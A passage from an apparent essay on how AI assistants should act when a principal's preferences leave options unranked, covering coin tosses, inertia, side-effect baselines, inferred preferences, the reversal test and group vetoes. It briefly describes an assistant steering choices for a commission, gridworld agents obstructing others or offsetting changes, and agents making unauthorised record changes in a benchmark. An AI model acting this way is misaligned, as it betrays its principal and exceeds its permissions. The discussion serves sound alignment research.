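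In the money pump, the traveller's preferences permitted both bad swaps but did not compel either, and the assistant made them because of how the coin landed. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay on artificial agents that lack complete preferences, separates two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The essay proposes a rule for meeting such standards in which the agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps.

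### Evaluating options and acting on the result

*Choices Without Preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, bases a theory on this distinction. It divides rational choice into preference theory, which concerns how a person evaluates options, and implementation theory, which concerns how a person acts when the evaluation leaves options unranked. Two people with identical preferences can implement them differently. One may be conservative and keep what is there, while another makes an arbitrary choice once and then stays consistent with it. *Choices Without Preferences* defends both as effective ways to act on incomplete preferences.

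The paper also argues that conservatism explains the endowment effect better than loss aversion, the theory that people feel losses more strongly than gains. In one study, 470 business students at the University of California, San Diego, each saw a picture of a university mug and stated one cutoff price. On average, those who imagined owning the mug would sell it for anything above $11.23, while those who imagined buying it would pay anything below $7.02, which is the usual endowment effect. Two other groups imagined owning nothing and choosing between the mug and some money. Students asked when they would take the money gave an average cutoff of $9.50, above which they would take it. Those asked when they would take the mug gave an average cutoff of $7.36, below which they would choose the mug.

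Ownership cannot explain the gap of about $2 between the groups that owned nothing. The study's wording came from research on vague words, in which people put the shortest "tall" man at 181.5 centimetres and the tallest "not tall" man at 160.5, and would not call men between those heights either one. *Choices Without Preferences* suggests that people are similarly reluctant to say they would take the mug or the money when unsure what the mug is worth to them. If so, part of what looks like attachment to the status quo is reluctance to make an arbitrary commitment. The prices were imaginary, though, and the gap among owners and buyers was not significantly larger than the gap among choosers, so the study doesn't show how much ownership adds.

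Computer simulations in the paper's supplement compare the policies. Each simulated trader held two goods, each with two qualities between 0 and 1, and ranked goods only by Pareto dominance. In each of 50 rounds, the trader could swap one of its goods for a randomly drawn alternative. Under the random policy, traders tossed a coin whenever their preferences did not settle the matter. Under the status quo policy, they refused all such swaps. Under the precedent policy, they tossed a coin the first time, then treated the result and everything that followed from it by transitivity as binding. The researchers gave identical offers to pairs of traders following different policies, and ran each comparison a million times to measure how often one trader ended with a clearly better pair of goods than the other.

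Both disciplined policies, precedent and status quo, often beat the random policy. The random policy never beat the precedent policy, and it beat the status quo policy in only 0.24 per cent of runs. The precedent policy beat the status quo policy in only 0.34 per cent of runs and never lost to it, presumably because the precedent policy sometimes made pairs of trades that were beneficial only when made together.

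This changed when precedents could be forgotten. When each precedent had a 1 per cent chance of vanishing in every round, the status quo policy sometimes came out ahead of the precedent policy, and at 10 per cent its advantage was much larger. An assistant that begins each session without a record of the last one forgets far more than that, and so do several assistants that act for the same person without sharing notes. Leaving things alone still works well in these cases, because the assistant only needs to know what is currently booked.

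This is a good reason to prefer inertia to remembered coin tosses, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a fixed weight, which an assistant can keep in a settings file. Precedents can be nearly as compact if they are stored as a lower and an upper limit on the weight, as *Choices Without Preferences* suggests. If a coin toss had selected (8, 3) over the booking, the assistant would raise the lower limit on cheapness from 0.3 to 0.4. With any weight in the new range, (8, 3) scores at least 5, so the assistant would refuse (4.8, 4.8) without another toss. The simulations also used random offers, while a travel company can design its offers to exploit whatever the assistant has forgotten.

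So a consistent arbitrary policy is about as coherent as inertia. But these results concern people who choose for themselves. If I toss a coin about my own train and then stick to the result, it affects only me. An assistant that does the same for a traveller has decided how much the traveller's comfort is worth, and will apply that answer to every later trip.

### Whose trade-off is it?

One argument for inertia is that an assistant lacks the authority to settle a trade-off its principal has left open. The traveller has asked the assistant to manage a booking, and may not have asked it to decide how thrifty to be. Wang suggests that people may want to reserve some value trade-offs for themselves even if machines become able to make them. Engineers already make such trade-offs when they set the weights in a self-driving car. They set them because the car needs a number, and Wang observes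 that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

Keeping the booking is also a decision. An assistant that believed the weight on cheapness was below 0.4 would do the same, so a thrifty traveller could complain that the inert assistant had sided with comfort. That complaint is fair for this one trip. But the inert assistant differs from one with that belief in two ways. First, it draws no conclusion about the traveller and judges the next offer by the whole range of weights again. Second, it makes only changes that the traveller would endorse under any admissible weighting, so the traveller can only have reason to regret what was already there or what the assistant declined to do. How much this second difference matters depends on whether there is reason to respect the existing state, for example because the traveller chose it.

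Inertia also limits what a disloyal assistant can do. Suppose the travel company supplies the assistant and earns a commission on (8, 3). If the assistant may pick freely among unranked trips, it can choose (8, 3) over the booking every time, and the traveller could not object that the trip was worse. Under inertia, it has this freedom only among trips that improve on the booking. A fair coin toss, or a weight fixed before any offers arrive, would also prevent the steering, but the traveller would have to check that the toss was fair or that nobody chose the weight with the commission in mind.

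If the traveller says "use your judgement", the argument from authority mostly stops applying, because the traveller has let the assistant decide the trade-off. Otherwise, the argument supports asking the traveller at least as strongly as it supports leaving things alone.

### Commitment

Ruth Chang's work suggests why someone else might be unable to settle the matter. On her view, the options in a hard choice are on a par, so the reasons the world supplies favour neither. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls these given reasons and argues that people can add reasons of another kind by an act of will. Someone torn between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and so gain a reason to become a philosopher that did not exist before. Unlike a promise, this commitment does not depend on another person accepting it, and the person who made it can withdraw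 it a moment later.

Chang holds that commitment can create reasons only where given reasons have run out, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. This is her reply to the objection that commitment would make reasons too easy to create. An assistant need not take sides on whether commitment creates reasons or merely changes what a person wants, because either way the person has a new preference afterwards.

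A traveller might commit to living cheaply so as to retire early. A weight of 0.3 on cheapness is then no longer admissible, and the (8, 3) trip may become clearly better than the booking. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang holds that machines cannot exercise this power to commit for us, however sophisticated they are. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) likewise argue that fully autonomous robots lack it. An assistant might still predict that the traveller would choose thrift. But according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which reports a talk by Chang, a correct prediction is no substitute for the commitment, and the values of people and machines will diverge if the person never commits. If the assistant acted on its prediction, the traveller would take an uncomfortable train because of a commitment they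 had not made.

Chang's view counts against coin tosses more clearly than it supports inertia. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that the way two options compare can make it permissible to toss a coin if they are incomparable, if it is indeterminate which is better, or if the chooser is uncertain, but never if they are on a par. Her objection to tossing a coin therefore depends on her controversial claim that parity exists and differs from incomparability. She also considers it rational to drift, which means choosing an option without putting oneself behind it, perhaps because it is the safest or easiest. An inert assistant drifts on the traveller's behalf, but so does one that always picks the trip with the fewest forms. Chang recommends building machines that recognise hard choices and bring a person in. Keeping the booking lets the traveller commit later, but only while the company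 keeps the offer open.

### Wang's resolution problem

Wang reaches a similar conclusion without relying on parity. In Wang's account, an agent resolves a hard choice when it forms a preference it previously lacked by deliberating, without learning anything new. People can do this by changing what they care about, but Wang claims that no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in the same way, and calls this the Resolution Problem. Some systems modify their own reward models, but only within learning procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang treats the limitation as a fact on which experts agree and does not try to prove it.

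If engineers built an agent that could rewrite its objectives, it might adopt ones that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be harder to trace. Wang notes that resolving a hard choice requires only small adjustments to those objectives, within set limits, but doubts that anyone could draw the limits precisely.

A more basic difficulty for an assistant is that if it deliberated about the two trips and came to put a weight of 0.6 on cheapness, it would have a preference but the traveller still would not. Machines that resolve hard choices might be useful where they decide in their own right, but a personal assistant needs its principal to resolve them.

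Wang's best argument against coin tosses is that a random pick breaks the causal link between what an agent values and what it does, and so partly releases the agent from responsibility for the outcome. Wang reasons that AI agents will have to resolve hard choices if we ever want to hold them accountable for those choices. Wang admits that this is a big "if", because most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all.

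The point is stronger when applied to the people around the assistant. A traveller who asks why the booking changed should get an answer that someone can check, such as "it was cheaper and more comfortable". "The coin came up heads" is not much of an answer, although whoever chose to use a coin is still responsible for that choice. An inert assistant can always give a reason for a change, but so can an assistant with a fixed weight. Accountability, like coherence, is therefore a reason not to flip coins, but it doesn't settle whether inertia is better than a consistent policy. Wang doesn't include leaving things as they are among the ways to deal with a hard choice, and lists only handing it to a person, picking arbitrarily, or letting the machine resolve it.

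### When picking is the right thing to do

Sometimes the task itself requires a choice. Suppose someone sends an assistant to buy milk without naming a brand. The shop has an ordinary milk and a more expensive organic one, and the buyer's values permit paying anywhere from 50p to £1.50 extra for organic. If organic costs 80p more, those values do not rank the two. The status quo, having no milk, is dominated because either milk is better on every weighting the buyer's values permit. The inertia rule itself therefore requires the assistant to buy one, but does not determine which.

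A self-driving car must choose a path at every time step, and Wang points out that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and create serious hazards. Wang expects the same problems in automated trading and some uses of AI in medicine and war. In these settings the designer has to give the system some way of picking. Picking at random is fast, takes little computation, and may be fairer.

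Low stakes are another good reason to pick arbitrarily. Wang finds it entirely appropriate to choose arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but unfitting for Sartre's student to toss a coin between his mother and the war. Chang objects to the coin toss even in some minor choices, since she thinks hairstyles and toaster ovens can be on a par and people can shape who they are by committing to one. This disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because Chang means that the way the options compare does not justify tossing a coin. Other considerations still might, and she gives saving time as an example. Someone who delegates the choice of a toaster has probably decided that it doesn't merit much of their time.

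Even for milk, picking consistently is better than tossing a coin. Suppose ordinary milk costs £1.20 this week and £1 next week, while organic costs £2 and then £2.20. The difference is 80p in the first week and £1.20 in the second, so the options are unranked both times. One time in four, an assistant that tosses a coin each week will buy ordinary milk this week and organic next week, for £3.40. The same two cartons would have cost £3 in the opposite order. An assistant that always valued organic milk at an extra £1 would have bought them in the cheaper order, and no fixed value would produce the more expensive one. Inertia doesn't help here, because the milk runs out each week.

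Flipping a coin therefore wastes 10p on average every two weeks. If prices kept alternating like this, a household would lose £2.60 a year, which is less than most people would pay to avoid being asked about milk. A caterer that made the same pair of purchases 100,000 times would lose £10,000, and could avoid this loss by writing down one figure for what organic milk is worth.

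## Whose status quo is kept, and measured from when?

In the trip example, the booking stayed the same if the assistant did nothing, but many things an assistant looks after change on their own. Suppose a woman pays £120 a year for a newspaper subscription that renews automatically on 1 June. Her values permit her to price another year of the paper at anything from £80 to £160, so they do not rank renewing against cancelling. Under the inertia rule, the assistant should keep the status quo, but letting the subscription renew changes her bank balance, and cancelling it changes what she reads. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, points out that different outcomes can count as the status quo by different criteria. The assistant therefore cannot apply the rule until someone chooses a baseline as the status quo.

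### Three baselines

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to stop AI systems from causing side effects, which are changes that a task does not call for. The usual example is a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. At each step they subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that the agent received

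r − β × d(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far s has moved from s′, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. They compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began work.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
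- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. For an assistant deciding what to do next, this means whatever will happen if it does nothing from now on.

Suppose the assistant took over the subscriber's accounts on 1 March. In April it moved the subscription to her new email address, and the newspaper's website switched off automatic renewal in the process. The assistant notices this on 31 May, when it can still switch renewal back on.

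| Baseline | If the assistant never touched the subscription | If it switched renewal off in April |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | She has the paper and the £120; no option keeps both | The same |
| Never acted | The paper renews, so leave it alone | The paper renews, so switch renewal back on |
| Nothing from now on | The paper renews, so leave it alone | The paper lapses, so leave it alone |

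On 1 March the subscriber had both a newspaper and an unspent £120. After 1 June she cannot have both. Compared with that starting state, renewing leaves her £120 worse off and cancelling leaves her somewhere between £80 and £160 worse off, so her values do not rank the two losses either. A designer could define the starting state more narrowly, as the settings on her account, and then the assistant should switch renewal back on. But if the assistant takes a new starting state each morning, renewal is already off in the one for 31 May, and the assistant should leave it off.

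The choice of baseline matters more under the inertia rule than it did in this research. Krakovna and colleagues wanted an agent to break eggs to make an omelette but not to break a vase to take a short cut, and a large enough reward can outweigh their penalty. The inertia rule has no β to set such a trade-off, so a gain under one admissible weighting, however large, cannot make up for a loss under another.

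### Obstruction and covering tracks

A baseline fixed in the past can make an agent obstruct other people. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid that an agent moves around. A conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes equally long whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. When the agent was penalised for distance from the starting state, using either of the two distance measures that did best overall, it knocked the sushi off so that nobody could eat it. On a scale from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, it scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1, because the customer also eats the sushi in a world where the agent does nothing.

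A cruder measure, which records only how hard it is to return to the baseline, did not lead to obstruction here. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect its behaviour. The subscriber's assistant is in a similar position when it tries to preserve both the paper and the money.

Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, quote a 2016 warning from Dario Amodei and others that such an agent "will resist any other source of change", including the actions of other agents. An assistant that looks after a shared document, for example, might take the version of 1 March as its status quo. Under the inertia rule, it should then undo all of a colleague's later edits except those that are better by every admissible weighting.

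The inaction baseline causes a different problem. In a second gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline, where the agent never acts, the vase breaks. With several of the distance measures, the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and then put it back on the belt, which returned the world to the baseline. Researchers call this offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents it because each change counts only once, when the agent makes it.

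But an agent should sometimes undo what it has done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should reverse changes that were only a means to its task and keep those that were its goal. By that test, the assistant should switch renewal back on if it changed the setting by accident, and leave it off if the subscriber had asked it to stop automatic renewal. None of the three baselines gives both answers, because the answer depends on why the setting changed.

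### How an earlier act becomes the next status quo

The stepwise baseline can also hide an agent's own mistakes. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later. It then breaks without any further action by the agent, so the baseline includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare, at the time of each action, a simulated future that follows from the action with one that follows from doing nothing.

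If the assistant had made this comparison in April, it would have seen that the newspaper would lapse if it changed the setting and renew if it didn't. Her values do not rank these futures, so the inertia rule would have required the assistant to leave the setting alone. On 31 May, the newspaper will lapse if the assistant does nothing, so following the rule now preserves the result of the assistant's mistake. A dishonest assistant that wanted the newspaper to lapse would need to break the rule only once, in April, and could follow it afterwards.

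"If the assistant had never acted" avoids this, but it could mean either that the assistant was present and idle or that there was no assistant. The difference matters because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent can influence the world just by being present. The subscriber may ignore renewal reminders because she has an assistant to deal with them, so if the assistant is idle, the subscription renews. Without an assistant, she would have read the reminder and decided for herself, and if her preferences don't rank the options, nobody can say what she would have done. The counterfactual also gets harder to work out the longer the assistant has been at work, because small actions can have large and unpredictable consequences.

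Doing nothing may also be dangerous. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a car on a highway will probably crash if the system driving it stops acting. Almost anything is better than a crash by every admissible weighting, so with that baseline the inertia rule permits almost anything. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that spills coffee while driving on a winding road. If the agent had done nothing, the car would have crashed and the coffee would have spilt anyway. Under the inertia rule, only the further condition that no other available option beats the chosen one would rule out the spill.

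### Relative reachability and what came after it

To measure how far a state is from the baseline, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, the average loss of access to possible states of the world:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in x and 0 if it can never get there from s. In the version that counts delay, R(s, x) is between 0 and 1 if the agent needs several steps to reach x. Because of the "max", losing access to a state adds to the penalty, but gaining access does not reduce it.

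Suppose a newspaper charges existing readers £120 to renew, but charges anyone who lets a subscription lapse £180 to return. If we ignore delay and the money already spent, we can count three states: subscribed at £120, subscribed at £180 and unsubscribed. If renewal is the baseline, a lapse makes only the £120 subscription unreachable, so d = 1/3. If a lapse is the baseline, renewing makes none of the states unreachable, so d = 0. The measure favours keeping options open, whether or not the subscriber cares about them. Krakovna and colleagues recognised this limit and suggested giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

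In the gridworld tests, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well with the stepwise baseline. Attainable utility is a related measure that tracks how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals. With either measure, the agent pushed a box to a place from which the box could be recovered, instead of into a corner. The cruder measure failed this test because it gave the maximum penalty wherever the agent moved the box.

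This line of work is now mostly historical. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) objected that an agent that avoids every departure from a baseline may also avoid good ones. They had agents learn from feedback which effects people mind. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) observes that the measures work only in fairly simple settings, partly because the agent must observe the whole state of its world. Some researchers still use them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, considers the same three baselines and chooses the stepwise one.

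According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers now study the side effects of assistants built on language models mostly by testing finished agents, for example with simulated tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the baseline with a list of permissions. Its benchmark gives agents office tasks in email, calendars and support tickets. Any successful change to the records that the user did not authorise counts as damage, apart from some routine bookkeeping. Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of runs included at least one such change.

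Permissions settle the April case more easily than baselines do, because nobody authorised the assistant to switch off renewal. But they do not answer the original question. An agent that changes nothing can never cause damage by this measure, so it may always let the newspaper subscription renew, which is the default the newspaper company set.

### Does the existing state deserve weight?

A baseline fixes which state the assistant protects but doesn't show that the state is worth protecting. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people who have been living and acting in a place have already arranged it to suit themselves. Suppose a robot finds an unbroken vase in a room that its owner, Alice, often walks through. Vases break easily, so she has probably been taking care not to hit it. The robot can conclude that it should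 take care too, even though Alice never mentioned vases.

Their algorithm turns this into a calculation. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and that she has acted for some number of steps before the robot arrives. She nearly always picks the best action when much is at stake and acts almost at random when little is. For each possible set of weights θ, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the observed state s₀:

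p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ).

It then looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, allowing for a prior assumption about which weights are likely. The robot acts on a combination of this inferred reward and its task reward.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five gridworlds. In the first, the robot reached a door without breaking a vase. In the second, it also avoided stepping on a moving toy train. A rival method, which penalised any departure from the starting features, broke the train at once to stop it from moving. Krakovna and colleagues had expected Shah's method to obstruct change as well, because it relies on the starting state. The train result is evidence against that, but it comes from only one small test.

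The next two tests show that a state can contain evidence for changing it. In the first, Alice had left two apples in a basket, and the robot, which had no other task, picked more. In the second, one of two batteries was gone and the toy train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and used the remaining battery to power it. In the harder version, where the robot's task did not mention the train, both rival methods let the train stop because they treated using a battery as a side effect. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether a robot should carry out tasks it has only inferred.

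The algorithm failed the fifth test. The vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. Both methods that penalise change left the vase alone. The algorithm also avoided the vase when the researchers did not tell it where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she could have broken the vase.

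These results depend on features the researchers chose by hand and on complete knowledge of how each small world works. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), simulated histories backwards from the observed state and recovered fairly good behaviour in simulated robots from a few examples. It still concluded that the state of the environment cannot fully replace other information about the reward.

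### States that nobody chose, or that someone else chose

The strength of this evidence depends on how the state came about. Suppose someone who would miss the newspaper keeps it in 95 per cent of years. Someone who would not miss it keeps it in only 20 per cent of years if she must renew by hand, but in 80 per cent if renewal is automatic, because she has to remember to cancel. After four renewals by hand, the existing subscription is about 500 times as likely if she would miss the newspaper as if she would not. After four automatic renewals, it is only twice as likely, and the newspaper's renewal terms had more to do with the present state than the subscriber did. Shah and colleagues left for future work the case of a place shaped by several people with different goals.

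Some states are also good although nobody arranged them. Shah and colleagues mention the oxygen in the air, which their algorithm would not learn to protect because people need it but did not put it there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, explain that humans evolved to need what the Earth already had. They count an agent as harmful if the outcome is worse than the course of events with no AI agent. Their other two reasons for thinking that this course reflects human preferences are that people have improved the world in the past and that they would go on improving it. All three reasons concern what is typical of the world as a whole, and none makes it likely that a particular website's default suits a particular customer.

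Even if the principal chose the current state, her choice is a weaker reason to keep it than it seems. Shah's argument concerns unknown preferences. If the subscriber loves the newspaper and the assistant doesn't know it, her past renewals are evidence that she does. But if her preferences don't rank the options, her renewals can't be evidence of a ranking, and they show only that her values permitted her to renew.

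Nebel discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. This reason does not depend on information. Nebel illustrates it with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more, but the new children do not make up for the loss of the old ones. If Cohen is right, an assistant that sorts family photographs or tends an old garden should give extra weight to what is already there. This is harder to believe about a newspaper subscription. Nebel's own example of a status quo that seems to deserve no extra weight is driving on the left in Britain. If a genie could switch the country to the right with no accidents, confusion or expense, many people would not see the current practice alone as a reason to refuse.

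### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check whether a preference for the present state has a good reason behind it. Someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse is asked about a change in the opposite direction. If they also think that would make things worse, they need to explain why the present amount happens to be best. Few of the values a quantity could take are better than all those near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for debates about raising human intelligence, where many people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it.

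They cite a survey of California electricity customers that shows why such a check is useful. The customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group received. In the second group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their own service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. If an assistant had asked these customers whether they were happy with their supply, their answers would mostly have reflected which supply they already had.

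Suppose the newspaper also sells a weekend edition for £60 a year and a package with its archive for £180, and the subscriber's values rank neither against the daily paper at £120. An inert assistant keeps the daily paper. It can answer the reversal test by saying that neither alternative is better by every admissible weighting, which does not imply that £120 is the best amount to spend. But it would have kept whichever of the three plans she started with. If she ended up on the £120 plan by accident, through a free trial, it is reasonable to ask why that should determine which plan she keeps.

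Bostrom and Ord discuss several good answers to their test, and three of them have counterparts in an assistant's work. Evolution may have tuned a quantity such as the size of the heart. Similarly, someone who has adjusted a thermostat for years has probably found a good setting, unless the house or the family has changed since. The trouble of switching can also outweigh the benefit. Finally, a change may risk a large loss for a small benefit. Bostrom and Ord stress, however, that uncertainty alone is no reason to keep things as they are, since a change can also turn out better than expected.

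An extended version of the test deals with a status quo that is itself changing. Imagine that a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so their intelligence will rise. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add more poison to keep things as they are, and conclude that a rise in intelligence was never bad in itself. In the newspaper case, suppose the company will move every reader to the £180 package unless they opt out. An assistant whose baseline is "nothing from now on" lets this happen, although it would refuse the same package at the same price if the company merely offered it. It has no objection to the package and no reason to want it, so its decision depends only on how the company presents the change.

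The reversal test has limits. Nebel treats it as fallible evidence of irrational bias, and argues that many preferences for the status quo pass it if Cohen is right about existing things of value. Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in a narrower range of circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of possible values is more likely to contain a best one. The test also applies only to quantities that can go up or down, and many of an assistant's decisions, such as whether to delete a file, do not involve one.

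### Several principals and the veto

Many assistants act for a couple, a team or a company. The natural way to extend the inertia rule to these cases is to pool every principal's admissible weightings. The assistant then makes a change only if it is better by all of them, so any one principal can block any change.

Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, share an assistant and split the £120 annual cost of a newspaper that only Ana reads. The paper is worth £70 a year to her and nothing to Ben, so compared with having no newspaper, she gains £10 a year and he loses £60. Each has complete preferences, but they have no shared ranking because Ana prefers renewing and Ben prefers cancelling. Ana's veto keeps the newspaper if renewal is the status quo, and Ben's veto keeps it out if having no newspaper is the status quo.

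The flatmates can do better if they can pay each other. With renewal as the status quo, Ben could offer Ana £20 to cancel. She would lose £70 worth of reading but save her £60 share and receive £20, leaving her £10 better off. Ben would save £60 and pay £20, so the assistant could accept the deal on behalf of both. With no newspaper as the status quo, Ana cannot make Ben a worthwhile offer, since she would have to pay him more than £60 to gain £10. The flatmates therefore end up without a newspaper in both cases, but Ben has to pay for this only when renewal is the status quo.

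The veto has advantages. Without it, the assistant would have to decide how to weigh Ana's loss against Ben's gain, which neither has asked it to do. It also protects the less assertive flatmate from an assistant that follows whoever gives it the most instructions. And people can plan if they know that shared arrangements will not change without their consent.

The main fault of keeping the present status quo is that it rewards whoever gains from it, whether or not they have any right to those gains. If Ana signed Ben up without asking, she can now demand nearly £60 to let him out, and the next flatmate who wants such an arrangement will know to set it up before the assistant arrives. Nebel concedes that where there is injustice or harm, keeping the status quo preserves something bad. In such cases, a baseline from before Ana signed Ben up would be fairer, but the assistant would have to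 judge who wronged whom to choose it.

A veto can also block changes that nobody opposes. A third flatmate who is indifferent to newspapers would block cancellation, because it is not better by their weightings. The group can fix this by requiring only that a change be worse for nobody and better for someone. That doesn't help if the third flatmate's preferences do not rank the options, since cancelling would then be worse by some of their weightings. The problem gets worse as the group grows. If each principal independently has an 80 per cent chance of finding a change better, two principals will both favour 64 per cent of changes, and ten will all favour about 11 per cent.

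Assistants also affect people who are not their principals and have no veto. Klassen and McIlraith propose that an agent should choose a plan that keeps as many of other agents' goals as possible within reach. In their example, a robot truck spills oil wherever it drives, which may stop a beaver from reaching a tree or a pile of wood and a raccoon from reaching a fountain. The truck would have to clean four squares to keep all three goals possible, but it can clean only three. It can preserve either both of the beaver's goals or one goal for each animal. Counting goals ranks these plans equally, whereas giving each animal a veto would rule out both, because each plan blocks an animal from something it could reach before the truck arrived.

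## What does leaving things alone cost?

Under the inertia rule, a single admissible weighting is enough to block a change, even when the assistant has only one principal. The traveller's assistant refused to swap the (5, 5) booking for (8, 3) because (8, 3) scored lower with a weight of 0.3 on cheapness. One such refusal leaves the traveller no worse off than before, but several in a row can leave them with a worse trip than the assistant could have arranged.

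### Refusing one change at a time

Suppose the booking consists of a train and a hotel, and scores (5, 5) for cheapness and comfort. Taking a coach instead of the train adds 3 points for cheapness and subtracts 2 for comfort, which gives (8, 3). A better hotel does the reverse and gives (3, 8). On Monday the assistant refuses the coach because, with a weight of 0.3 on cheapness, the score would fall from 5 to 4.5. On Wednesday it refuses the better hotel because, with a weight of 0.7 on cheapness, the score would fall by the same amount. If it had made both changes, the trip would have scored (6, 6), which is one point better under every weighting.

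The traveller has ended up with a dominated outcome, although the assistant followed the rule correctly both times. An assistant that tossed a coin over each offer would have kept (5, 5) only one time in four, and it can lose money in other sequences. An assistant with a fixed weight would never have kept (5, 5). It would accept both changes if the weight were between 0.4 and 0.6, only the coach if the weight were higher, and only the hotel if it were lower.

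Starting the traveller off with one of the changes already made wouldn't help. From (8, 3), the better hotel would, at a weight of 0.7, lower the score from 6.5 to 6, so the assistant would refuse it.

If both offers are open at once and the assistant considers them as a package, the rule works well, because the package beats the booking by every weighting and the assistant takes it. The loss depends on when offers arrive and how someone has divided up the decision. A company that used one assistant for transport and another for hotels would miss the improvement even if both offers arrived together. The number of packages also grows quickly, since 20 separate yes-or-no changes can be combined in more than a million ways.

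Mandler defends the status quo as protection for people who cannot rank their options, but the two refusals show a limit to this defence. Sticking with the status quo protects the traveller from a series of bad swaps, but it also blocks a good series in which each step involves a sacrifice.

### How the range of weightings affects what passes

Whether the assistant accepts the coach depends on how far apart the traveller's admissible weights are, because (8, 3) beats the booking only when the weight on cheapness is above 0.4. The assistant accepts the coach if the weights range from 0.45 to 0.55 but not if they range from 0.3 to 0.7, although both ranges are centred on 0.5. In general, it accepts a change that gains g points for cheapness and loses l points for comfort only if the lowest admissible weight on cheapness is above l/(g + l).

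The table shows how quickly the rule becomes restrictive. The last column covers only changes that improve one aim and worsen the other, on the assumption that every such direction of change is equally likely.

| Weights on cheapness | Cheapness needed to make up for one point of comfort | Accept the coach? | Trade-offs left unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | More than 1 | Yes | None, apart from exact ties |
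| 0.45 to 0.55 | More than 1.22 | Yes | 13% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | More than 2.33 | No | 48% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | More than 9 | No | 86% |
| 0 to 1 | No amount is enough | No | 100% |

More aims make this worse. With the widest possible range of weights, a change passes only if it harms no aim. If a change were equally likely to help or harm each aim, independently of the others, a quarter of changes would pass with two aims, but fewer than one in a thousand with ten.

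This gives designers an incentive to make the assistant's estimate of the range wide, because a wide estimate makes it less likely to impose an unwanted change. If the traveller's true range is 0.45 to 0.55 and the assistant assumes 0.3 to 0.7, it will refuse the coach even though the traveller's values clearly favour it. To an observer, this mistake looks the same as correctly leaving things alone because the traveller has no preference.

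Mandler describes a similar paralysis in public policy. People consistently report that a little more pollution would harm them much more than a little less would benefit them. Suppose a town's residents would demand £100 each to accept slightly dirtier air but would pay only £20 each for slightly cleaner air. If cleaner air would cost £50 per resident and dirtier air would save £50, a cost-benefit test rejects both changes, and it would do the same at many other levels of pollution. Mandler observes that economists often avoid this by using the smallest valuations people report, which biases their advice against public goods such as clean air. He proposes judging policies partly by whether people could still make the trades they made before, which does not require knowing their preferences. He does not conclude that governments must accept the arrangements they inherit.

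### A committee in which everyone has a veto

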